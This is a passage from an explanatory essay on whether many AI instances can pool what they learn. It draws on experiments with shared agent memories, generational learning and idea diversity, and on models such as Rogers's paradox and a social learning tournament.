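2. The software converts the entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When another instance starts a task, the software converts that task in the same way and looks for the entries closest to it.
4. It inserts a few of them into the instance's context.
5. The instance does the task, and its own experience goes into the store.

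*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes such a store for populations of AI agents that could use different models and have different goals. Any agent could add its experience or use what others had added.

An instance can't simply read the entire store. If each of the company's 1,000 instances wrote 20 notes of 50 tokens a day, the store would grow by a million tokens daily. An instance with room for a million tokens could read one day's notes but would have no space left for its work. The computing needed to read a context also rises roughly with the square of its length, so ten times as much text needs about 100 times as much computing.

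The shared experience is useful only if the system can find the right entries. The system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) retrieves only five pieces of experience at a time, and near-duplicates can crowd out other entries as the store grows. In the company above, 300 notes about one spreadsheet quirk could easily fill all five places. In the experiments, results improved when the software condensed each user's experience before sharing it, when it revised old entries instead of always adding new ones, and when it searched experience from the same website before searching more widely.

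The usual search methods find the most similar entries and can miss other relevant ones. An instance that forecasts a customer's revenue needs the note about the refund fault, but a note about rounding may not look much like a request for a forecast. Yamanaka and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They also point out that notes can contradict each other when the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. A model given two conflicting notes may follow either one or ignore both. It needs a tally of how often each action worked, which requires the software to retrieve all the relevant cases. Gradient averaging does something like this tallying automatically, since each example has only a small influence on the weights.

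Deciding what to write down is hard too, because nobody knows what later tasks will require. Yamanaka and colleagues tested this with questions about company rules and a limit of 100 document look-ups. An agent that saved only the answer to the current question lost the other information in the documents, so it had to fetch them again and used up its look-ups sooner. An agent that saved whole documents could answer later questions from them, but they took up more storage and context and left more processing for later.

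### What sharing adds in experiments

Agents that share experience usually do better than agents that don't, but they have usually also had more experience. A fair comparison would give both groups the same total experience and amount of computing, but few experiments do this.

Yamanaka and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents can pool experience. They compared ten agents that shared a memory and answered 50 questions each with a single agent that answered 500. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test in which answers require facts from more than one article. Both setups reached a success rate of 62%, averaged over eight repetitions, so the sharing agents did as well as the single agent with a tenth as many attempts each. However, the sharing agents apparently all worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so they could often look up another agent's success on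 a very similar question or even the same one. Agents serving different customers would presumably gain less from sharing.

*Learning to Share* (2026) compared teams of agents that attacked the same problem in parallel, with and without a shared memory. The software learned which intermediate steps were worth saving. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, sharing raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points for teams using Qwen3-32B, but only by 1.2 points for teams using GPT-5.1, a stronger model. It also cut the average completion time by 8.4 minutes. This is better evidence for sharing than a comparison with a single agent would be, because both sets of teams worked in parallel. The shorter times don't prove that both used the same total computing power, because the memory also takes computing power to train and maintain.

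*EpiCon* (2026) tested whether different systems could build on each other's experience, using two harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools and context). Each harness built a memory, and the other then added to it. With the enlarged memories, one original builder scored 2.1 points higher and the other 3.2 points higher on 4,388 new questions from eleven benchmarks. These gains are modest and may partly reflect the greater amount of experience in the enlarged memories. Letting each original builder add the same amount itself would have tested this. Even so, the memories worked across different models and harnesses, which merged weights can't do.

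The results for ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, leave a similar gap. Agents in the comparison had both their own and other users' experience, so the overall gain combines the effects of the two. According to *MemCo* (2026), the value of shared experience also depends on the receiving agent's environment and the decision it faces. For example, a trick that works on one airline's website may not work on another's.

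These experiments support pooling as a way to save time. An agent can skip work that another has already done, and ten agents can gather experience about ten times as fast as one. The experiments provide much less evidence that a pool of agents learns more than a single agent would from the same total experience.

### Generations of learners

One experiment did find such an advantage, although its agents were tiny and did not use language. It built on agents from Google DeepMind that learned from a demonstrator in real time. Those agents had to visit several places in a three-dimensional world in the right order, which they could discover by following an expert. The expert disappeared for part of the training, so they had to remember the route. After training, the agents could copy humans in worlds they had never seen and remember what they had copied, even though they had not trained on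 recordings of people. They learned within an episode, a single run through one world, without changing their weights.

That work covered only one handover, from expert to student. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used three tasks to test whether knowledge would build up over several handovers. To succeed, G generations that each learned for T steps had to outperform a single learner that trained for the same total of G × T steps.

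- In Memory Sequence, an agent had to work out a hidden string of digits. It gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each mistake.
- In Goal Sequence, it had to visit three types of goal in a hidden order on a grid of seven by seven squares, while seeing only the nine squares in front of it.
- In the travelling salesperson task, it had to find a short route through several cities without seeing where all of them were.

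The researchers first tested accumulation in context. They trained agents alongside an oracle, an artificial demonstrator that knew the answer but made deliberate mistakes. They then froze the weights, gave the agents new problems and replaced the oracle with the previous generation. Each new agent started with an empty memory and had several attempts. With four attempts, it could see its predecessors for all of the first, about two-thirds of the second, one-third of the third and none of the last. Its behavior on that last, unaided attempt became the demonstration for the next generation.

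To test accumulation in weights, the researchers trained a new network for every generation, starting from random weights. Each agent's chance of seeing the previous generation fell steadily from 100% to zero over the training run. The agents received no reward for imitation, so they copied only when copying helped them score.

Learning over generations worked better than learning in a single run in both settings. On Memory Sequence, agents that accumulated knowledge in context even outperformed the imperfect oracles they had trained with. When learning in weights, agents that had learned from one earlier generation outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the travelling salesperson task, the second generation also outperformed a single run five times as long, but later generations improved little.

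Some of these comparisons are weaker than they appear. When agents learned the travelling salesperson task in context, the long-lived agent learned little, so Cook and colleagues compared the generations only with a short-lived one. Each generation also had three to eight members, and on Goal Sequence the researchers picked the best one to teach the next generation. The G × T budget seems to count the steps of only one line of learners, so the generations may have used more experience in total. The experiments were also very small, and some finished in under 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

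Part of the advantage came from starting again. A network that trains for a long time can settle too early on a mediocre strategy and then fail to improve, a problem called primacy bias. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a single learner's network improved its performance, but combining resets with learning from earlier generations worked better than either did alone.

This result counts against the argument that exact copying is AI's great advantage. Copying the weights from each generation to the next would have been equivalent to one long training run, which did worse. The agents that did best inherited none of their predecessors' weights and relearned what they could by watching. Exact copying needn't be harmful, since a developer could still add resets or other sources of change, but copying alone would not have been enough in this experiment.

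The teacher's reliability also mattered. On Memory Sequence, agents trained with very accurate oracles accumulated less. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied too heavily on the demonstrator and did not learn to explore for themselves. Agents whose oracles behaved too randomly never learned to use a demonstration. On Goal Sequence, the best oracles were more accurate but still imperfect, probably because finding and following another agent around a grid is itself difficult. Even there, performance usually dropped slightly once the demonstrator was mostly or entirely gone.

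Imitation normally improves with better examples. Cook and colleagues contrast their finding with studies that show this. Unlike the learners in those studies, their agents had to surpass the teacher. Henrich's formula predicts a similar result for learners who copy the expert perfectly.

### Sutskever and Karpathy on pooling

In November 2025 Patel put his prediction about pooled experience to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In this version, instances of one model would learn every job in the economy at the same time and then combine what they learned.

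Sutskever agreed with much of this. He called continual learning important and described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. But when Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth. He did not say whether or how merging the instances' knowledge, which was Patel's idea, would work.

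Sutskever also doubted that one model would do everything. He expected different companies to specialise, as competitors usually do, because learning a complicated field would take a great deal of computing and experience. Patel objected that a single company could assign an instance to each job. Sutskever conceded the argument was valid but said his intuition still went the other way. He did not explain what would stop the company from pooling its instances' lessons. Changes that cancel each other out, forgetting and poor retrieval could all do so, at least for a time.

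Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, had given Patel a more sceptical view the same year. Patel had suggested that AI gets the benefits of culture automatically, since models can train on the same data and on one another. Karpathy replied that language models do not yet have a culture of their own. He said the simplest form of one would be a huge scratchpad that models edit as they read and work, and he wondered why no model writes books for other models to learn from. He thought models lacked the ability, and compared them to gifted children with excellent memories who don't really understand what they are doing.

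The shared memories of 2026 are clearly early versions of Karpathy's scratchpad, so that part of his description is already out of date. It is less clear whether they amount to a culture. Most of their entries record how to complete an assigned task, and in *EpiCon* a second contributor improved the first one's scores by only two or three points. A better test would run such a memory for many generations, replace the models along the way, and compare the result with one agent that had the same total experience and compute.

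## Would copying reduce the variety that discovery needs?

AI instances that share a memory could run for years and make few discoveries if they all built on the same early success. Suppose ten bakers each try a different bread recipe. The best loaf on the first day scores 60 out of 100, but its recipe can never get beyond 70. Another loaf scores only 50, but a month's work on its recipe would bring it to 95. If the bakers compare loaves that evening and all switch to the leading recipe, they will never reach 95, though one of them would have if each had kept working alone for a month.

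Distance, secrecy and stubbornness stop people from all switching to the same recipe at once. AI instances have less protection against this because they can share a result within seconds. They also run from the same weights, so they may all have picked the same recipe to begin with.

### What full sharing did to ten agents

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated the effect of sharing among simple agents in different networks. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd studied it in people, using a task where participants could combine two innovations into a new one. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022), Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues conclude from both studies that tightly connected groups soon conform, which helps when there is one clear route to the best answer. They add that partly connected groups do better on deceptive tasks, where the choice that looks best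 at first leads away from the best answer.

Nisioti and colleagues then tried this with ten learning agents. Each agent played its own copy of a game in which a player combines elements, such as earth and water, to make new ones. Later inventions earned larger rewards. Every agent stored its past moves in a memory and learned from them, and linked agents also copied samples of their experience into each other's memories. The researchers varied who was linked to whom:

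- In a fully connected group, every agent shared with every other.
- In a ring, each shared with its two neighbours.
- In a small-world network, agents formed tight clusters with a few long-distance links.
- In a dynamic network, agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited another group for a while.

One task had two routes that each ended in a modest reward. An agent could reach the best route only by going partway along both and combining what it found. At least one agent discovered it in 65% of runs with the dynamic network, 30% with the small-world network, 20% with the ring and none with the fully connected network.

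Another method that failed every time had ten workers send their gradients to one central learner, much as developers do when they average gradients in training. On an easy task with a single route, the same method was the fastest of all. It needed about 36,000 training steps, compared with 648,000 for a lone agent. (It used a different learning algorithm from the networks, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.)

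Adding agents helped the partly connected groups and hurt the fully connected ones. On the easy task, full sharing gave each agent a more varied memory but left the group as a whole with less varied experience, because the agents remembered much the same things. But on a task with ten routes, where there was more to explore, the agents that shared nothing had the least varied experience as a group, and the dynamic network again did best.

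The experiment used small networks in a symbolic game, which is very different from language models doing research. Each agent also trained its own network, so the experiment shows how sharing can affect a group, but not what happens when its members start out identical.

### Why a million copies might count as ten

Identical copies can waste effort even if they never communicate. Suppose every attempt at a problem receives a score, and copy i's score is

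**Xᵢ = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ**

Z is a component that all the copies share, such as a blind spot from training or a good instinct. Eᵢ is copy i's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between any two copies' scores. At r = 0 the copies are independent, and at r = 1 they all get the same score.

Every copy has the same Z, so adding copies can improve only the second term. Z is zero on average, so the expected best of N copies is √(1 − r) times the expected best of N independent searchers. The expected best of independent searchers is 1.54 for ten, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

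| Correlation between copies | Expected best of a million copies | Independent searchers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | fewer than 2 |

If the copies' results had a correlation of 0.9, a million copies would do about as well as ten independent searchers. The 0.9 is an assumption chosen for illustration. The calculation also assumes that every pair of copies is equally correlated, that each copy makes one attempt, and that somebody can pick out the best result. Copies that could see which attempts had failed might try more varied approaches in the next round.

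It also leaves out how good the average attempt is, which may matter more than anything in the table. Suppose a field has a thousand independent human researchers, whose best attempt is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above their average. A million copies with a correlation of 0.9 would match them if the copies' average attempt were 1.7 standard deviations better than the researchers'. So a very capable model could be rather repetitive and still do as well as a more varied group of people. The objection is strongest when the copies are about as good as the people they replace, or when a problem needs an idea that the model is very unlikely to have.

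### How alike are the answers?

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so copies with the same weights give different answers to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the answers differ. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. To compare the answers by meaning, they turned each one into a list of numbers, the same kind that a shared memory uses to search its notes. A similarity near 0 means that two texts have little in common, and 1 means that their lists point in exactly the same direction.

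In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were only somewhat less alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that a mixture of models may not bring real variety.

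*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores overstate the convergence. Two answers to the same request score as similar partly because they share a topic, length and tone, even when their ideas differ. In the re-analysis, pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

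Schaeffer and colleagues also gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the similarity isn't clear evidence of a hivemind, and neither team had human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer's team tried a small pilot with paid volunteers but gave up on it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

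Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, did compare GPT-4o with people. They analyzed ten fitness product ideas from each of 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, after excluding 22 other people who had spent too much time on other screens. To avoid judging ideas by their wording, they sorted each one by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. Of the 810 possible combinations, the people's ideas covered 208 and the model's covered 89.

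Much of the gap was there from the first idea. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered about 14.3 of the 28 categories, while those from GPT-4o covered 8.7 and those from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so ten sessions of the newer model started with almost the same idea. One test with fitness products can't establish a general trend, but it shows that a more advanced model doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas.

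None of these studies measures the r in the formula. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 can describe experiments with very different chances of success, and two very different proposals can fail because of the same mistake.

### Parallel researchers with the same hunches

Fitness products are quite different from science. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas that AI agents generated in 155 areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. They combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that guide a model through steps such as searching the literature and criticising its own ideas. Each run began with five related papers.

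AI ideas in the same area were more alike than human papers were, with an average distance of 0.554 between two ideas compared with 0.599 between two papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from (0.322) than the human papers that later cited them were (0.410). The AI ideas were more concentrated in all 12 fields except mathematics. GPT-5.4, the only closed commercial model among the five studied, had the narrowest range.

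A gap of 7.5% is modest, and the method may account for part of it. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, which pulls the collection towards the centre. The distances also depend on how the ideas are worded, the problem that Deng and colleagues tried to avoid. Not every comparison agrees, either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which tested agents that carry out whole studies, describes them as methodologically diverse.

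*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that every idea can look new compared with the existing literature while the pool of ideas shrinks, so judging ideas one at a time won't reveal the loss of variety. Something similar may already be happening among human scientists who use AI. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of over 41 million papers, which found that AI tools made individual researchers more productive but reduced the range of topics scientists studied.

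The most direct test of parallel AI researchers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents ran their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. Their score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

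One team of agents received only the problem, while each agent in another team also received a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents with directions kept exploring a wider range of approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached only 0.23.

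This is good evidence that variety helps, although it compares only one team of nine with another, and the directions may also have contained useful hints. The comparison doesn't explain why the first team converged, since the forum could have drawn everyone towards the leader.

Other results suggest that the shared weights contribute too. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, self-training was overrepresented there too. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three case studies at Arcadia Impact, independent reruns of automated research converged on the same strategies and failures.

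Sharing doesn't always narrow a search, though. Anthropic compared two ways of using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Agents that worked independently in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. A coordinated swarm that could look anywhere found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

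Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found, so the independent agents added just nine that the swarm had missed. The swarm may have avoided crowding because an agent gains nothing by finding a flaw that another agent has already reported, and so has a reason to look elsewhere. Agents in a contest for a single high score would have more reason to copy each other's discoveries.

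### What it costs to make copies differ

If lack of variety is the problem, an AI company can try to create more variety, and it would be worth spending a lot to do so. In the formula above, about 40 copies with a correlation of 0.5 do as well as a million copies with a correlation of 0.9.

**Different prompts** are the easiest option. Deng and colleagues told each of 99 GPT-4o sessions to answer as a different person. When the people were famous fitness entrepreneurs, the sessions covered 164 combinations. When they were ordinary characters drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the sessions covered 208, as many as the human participants. In a second study, they also had the model list short titles and revise them to be more distinct before writing full ideas. Together, the two techniques produced more variety than people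 did.

This takes a few lines of context and some extra tokens. The weights stay the same, so the copies can still exchange notes and internal states, and the company keeps almost all of its copying advantage. But the studies measured how widely the ideas ranged and didn't test whether anybody would buy the products. Random characters also produced less varied first ideas with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-4o. And a character such as a retired politician may be less useful in particle physics than in coming up with products.

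Simply asking for originality works less well. The agents in all of Tang and Yang's frameworks were told to be novel, and those in Agent Laboratory were told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before". Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the papers the agents started with, but also the most similar to one another. Copies given the same instruction can all depart from existing work in the same way.

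Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. Among answers whose idea was clear enough to classify, more imaginative prompts reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

An agent that can see what the others are doing can avoid their specific approaches. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a research environment called the Station, where agents are prompted to consider whether they are just following the others. They are then prompted to list up to three technical assumptions that everybody shares, and ways to challenge them. This makes sharing a source of variety, as it may have been in the security swarm without such prompts.

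**Different training** can increase variety by changing the model itself. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports training the small open model Qwen3-8B to propose research. The model's coverage of seven kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 is complete. The training sometimes replaced the model's chosen action with an unfamiliar one, and leaving out these replacements reduced coverage by 0.099, nearly half of the gain.

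However, a million copies of one such model would again share the same habits. A company that wanted many differently trained models would have to pay for each training run. Small LoRA corrections to the same starting weights would keep this affordable, but the more the copies diverged, the more their changes could interfere with one another when the company merged them.

Using models from different developers gives up more of the advantage, because their weights can't be merged and they can't easily exchange internal states. Tang and Yang's results suggest the gain in variety can be small. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap between the AI ideas and the human papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), another survey, concludes that the narrowing of ideas may be built into current models and that adding agents alone may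 not solve it.

**Delayed sharing** is the remedy that the network experiments suggest. A company could let small teams work apart for a week and then exchange results, as in Nisioti and colleagues' dynamic network. But some teams would repeat each other's dead ends, and good results would spread more slowly. The delay would not help with a plain fact, such as the refund fault, though for an open research question its benefits might far outweigh these drawbacks.

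It is hard to know how long AI systems should wait before sharing. Nisioti and colleagues found that the dynamic network did worse when its members shared too little, and nobody can tell in advance whether today's leading approach is a dead end. Still, a company with thousands of instances could have some teams share daily and others monthly, then compare the results. Human institutions can rarely control who talks to whom so precisely. When the teams did share, they could still pass on everything they had recorded.

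Of the three remedies, only different training gives up much of the advantage of copying, though delay gives up some speed. The remedies do require abandoning Bostrom's picture of a billion copies that synchronise everything every hour, at least for problems with tempting wrong answers.

### What Henrich and Evans expect

Henrich raised a version of this objection in 2025, when he spoke to Patel about copying mistakes and chance meetings. The action swaps in Qwen3-8B's training suggest that a developer can reintroduce something like those mistakes, but a random change is useful only if somebody notices when it is an improvement.

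Two years earlier, Brinkmann, Baumann, Henrich and colleagues had discussed variety at more length in *Machine culture*. They worried that market forces could leave the world with a few monolithic models and a narrower culture. They also discussed model collapse, in which repeated training on machine-made material reduces a model's outputs to a few common types. Small samples could start this process. An idea that appears in 1% of a model's outputs has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and a student that trains only on that sample may never produce it.

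Copying can also reduce variety in human culture, but people have habits that counteract this. If people conform to their neighbours rather than to the whole world, for example, each village becomes more uniform while the villages stay different from one another. Brinkmann and colleagues thought machines could probably find similar strategies without human help.

They also saw ways for machines to add variety. A model that has read the work of communities that never meet can combine their ideas. And AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and developed strategies better than human ones. A single system can go beyond what people know when every game has an unambiguous result. After its predecessor AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, human players also improved, partly by playing moves that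 neither people nor the program had played before. The article has 15 authors, so it doesn't show how much weight Henrich himself gives to each side.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the strongest case for variety as the route to more powerful AI, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents that differ from one another, and think it is almost certainly wrong to expect one giant mind that improves itself. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different tasks, let them disagree and then recombine the results.

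On this view, copying is useful for supplying workers, but how much a group achieves depends on roles, rules and structured conflict. Patel's "mega-Sundar", which sends out copies and reabsorbs what they learn, would then be less promising than a firm whose departments argue with each other. But Patel also wanted specialised copies and an outside check on the firm's plans, so the two views differ less than this comparison suggests.

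Evans and colleagues wrote an essay rather than running an experiment, and their historical argument is open to the same doubts as other accounts of what made humans successful. Their best evidence comes from earlier work in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced internal debates between different perspectives, and encouraging those debates improved accuracy. This suggests that one set of weights can produce useful disagreement, which fits the results with random characters. But agents that copy themselves also pass on any errors they learned in training, and if every side of a debate shares an error, adding debaters won't help find it.

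## How would AI systems know what is worth copying?

Exact copying preserves mistakes as faithfully as knowledge. Suppose one of the company's 1,000 instances misreads a screen and notes that the billing system rounds refunds the wrong way. By morning, every instance has copied the same false belief. If the note was true but an engineer fixed the system overnight, the instances will "correct" refunds that were already right. Copying only helps if somebody keeps finding out what is true and the copiers can tell which findings to trust.

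### Rogers's model

The best-known warning about copying comes from *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988). The anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which takes effort. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes less effort but may teach them outdated behaviour.

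In a slightly simplified version with made-up numbers, the right behaviour earns 10 points and any other earns nothing. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but uses 4 points doing so, leaving 6. Copying uses no points. In each generation, there is a 20% chance that the surroundings change and a new behaviour becomes the right one.

When copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy learned individually one generation ago. That information is still right 80% of the time, so copiers earn 8 points on average. When half the population copies, only half of the copiers get information that fresh. A quarter get information two generations old, worth 6.4 points, an eighth get information three generations old, and so on, for an average of 6.7. If a share p of the population copies and the chance of change is u, copiers earn 10(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

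| Share who copy | Average copier | Average individual learner | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Everybody | 0 | – | 0 |

Copiers have more offspring as long as they earn more, so their share of the population rises to 62.5%. At that point both types earn 6 points, and the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. *Rogers’ Paradox*, a textbook chapter, repeats the model as a simulation with 1,000 individuals. Average success again stayed close to that of individual learners, but success in single runs swung widely and sometimes fell far below that level, because each change left the copiers with outdated behaviour.

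In the table, the population does best when about 40% of its members copy. Natural selection pushes the share of copiers higher because each new copier benefits while making everyone else's information slightly older. Economists have found a similar free-rider problem in theory. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains that people who can watch others explore may explore too little themselves, although experiments have given mixed results.

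A company that runs all the instances can keep free-riding from spreading by deciding how many of them investigate and how many copy. It can also date every note and record whether the writer tested the claim or took it from someone else. If copiers used only information that somebody had worked out in the previous generation, they would earn 8 points however common they became, as long as a few individual learners remained. People often can't trace where a belief came from, so these records may give AI systems an advantage.

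Rogers assumed that culture had helped people settle in new habitats, and asked what his model lacked. The snerdwumps in his model don't prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, they don't improve on what they copy, and they don't consider the quality of the information before deciding whether to copy it.

### Checking before copying

The standard reply is that selective copiers can escape the paradox. In *Rogers’ Paradox Recast and Resolved* (2009), Rendell, Fogarty and Laland simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and compared two selective strategies with pure copying and pure individual learning. A "critical social learner" copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. A "conditional social learner" tries to learn alone first and copies only if that fails.

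Both strategies could make the population better off than individual learners. But under some conditions, individuals that copied at random outcompeted both, and the paradox remained. When individuals learned from their neighbours and their offspring settled nearby, copying could even spread while making the population worse off than if everyone had learned alone.

The reply also depends on an assumption that Rendell, Fogarty and Laland make explicit, which is that individuals can tell that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which one is right. Suppose everyone in the example is a critical social learner who can do this perfectly and without losing any points. In 80% of generations the copied behaviour still works and earns 10 points. In the other 20% it fails, and everyone uses 4 points to find a new one, leaving them with 6. The average is 9.2, so checking is worthwhile if it uses less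 than 3.2 points.

The check doesn't have to be very reliable. If each learner had a 50% chance of noticing that a copied behaviour was wrong, the long-run average would be 7.7 points. At 30% it would be 6.3, still slightly better than learning alone. If one learner misses an error, the next may catch it, so errors don't last long.

That calculation assumes that learners miss different mistakes, but instances with the same weights probably miss some of the same ones. Suppose they always noticed half of all kinds of mistake and never noticed the other half. They would earn 9.2 points on problems involving the first half and eventually nothing on problems involving the second. Their average would be 4.6, which is lower than that of individual learners. A company might therefore gain more from adding a second check that works differently than from adding a thousand instances that run the same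 one.

### A tournament for copiers

A later experiment was much more favourable to copying. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world, and received 104 entries. Each simulated agent could learn up to 100 behaviours, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In every round it made one of three moves:

- **Innovate:** learn a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
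- **Observe:** copy what another agent was doing, with some risk of error.
- **Exploit:** perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff.

Agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce. Innovating and observing each took one round, so copying saved no time, but the winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers changed it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. Copying did well even though 53% of the observations in the first stage taught an agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour.

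Copying worked because agents normally performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone watching saw behaviours that had already been selected. If payoffs average 10, the best of two behaviours picked at random will earn 15 on average under the tournament's distribution of payoffs, and the best of five about 23. A copier benefits from that selection without trying the alternatives. Copying did badly when the organisers removed the selection.

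Sharing everything is risky for AI systems. Someone who watches a baker sees the recipe the baker has settled on, but a full transcript of an AI instance's work also includes its untested guesses. Unless the shared notes record what worked, another instance could easily copy a guess that the first one later abandoned.

The two best strategies also trusted old information less. They estimated a behaviour's current payoff as

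**w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)**

where w is the payoff when the agent learned about it, i is the number of rounds since then, p is the estimated chance of change per round and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose m is 5 and p is 10%. A behaviour that paid 20 ten rounds ago has an estimated payoff of 10.2. One that paid 12 two rounds ago comes out at 10.7, so the agent should choose it despite the lower figure in its memory. Shared memories could use the same rule, with a high p for share prices and a very low one for theorems.

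The winning strategies did well partly at other agents' expense. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues also ran populations in which every agent used the same strategy, and these tended to do worse the higher that strategy had finished in the tournament. Agents that only copied did especially badly when they never copied the wrong behaviour by mistake, because those mistakes had been their only source of new behaviours. Discountmachine still won without such errors when other strategies were there to innovate. A company that gave every instance the winning strategy would have no instances left to innovate.

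### Two kinds of cultural selection

Unlike the tournament agents, which couldn't recognise one another, people choose whom to learn from. In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) argue that this choice made fast cumulative culture possible. They distinguish two ways useful knowledge can spread.

In the slower process, people with useful knowledge have more children, who learn it from them. Something similar may be happening among bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia. Some wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food, and daughters learn this from their mothers. There is some evidence that mothers who use sponges have more offspring. In the faster process, people with useful knowledge attract more learners, so an improvement can spread within a generation.

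Birch and Heyes think the faster process needed explicit rules about whom to copy. One rule they give as an example is to learn stone toolmaking from whoever makes the most symmetrical shapes. Learners needn't understand why a new technique is better, as long as it makes the tools more symmetrical and they copy it accurately. Birch and Heyes present their account of how these rules evolved as a hypothesis to test.

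Both processes have rough equivalents in AI. When a company keeps the model that performs best and makes more copies of it, results determine what spreads, as they do among the dolphins. When instances choose which notes to use, what spreads depends on how well their rules identify good notes. If toolmakers polished bad tools until they looked symmetrical, judging tools by symmetry would start to spread bad technique. Confident wording or a long list of citations could similarly lead AI instances to use bad notes.

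Instances could use experience to learn better rules for what to copy. Research since the 1980s has documented at least 26 human strategies for social learning, such as copying the majority or successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain key parts of this collection. An instance that tracked which sources had led to good results could presumably learn such strategies too, but only on tasks where it found out the results.

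### What AI agents copied on a public wiki

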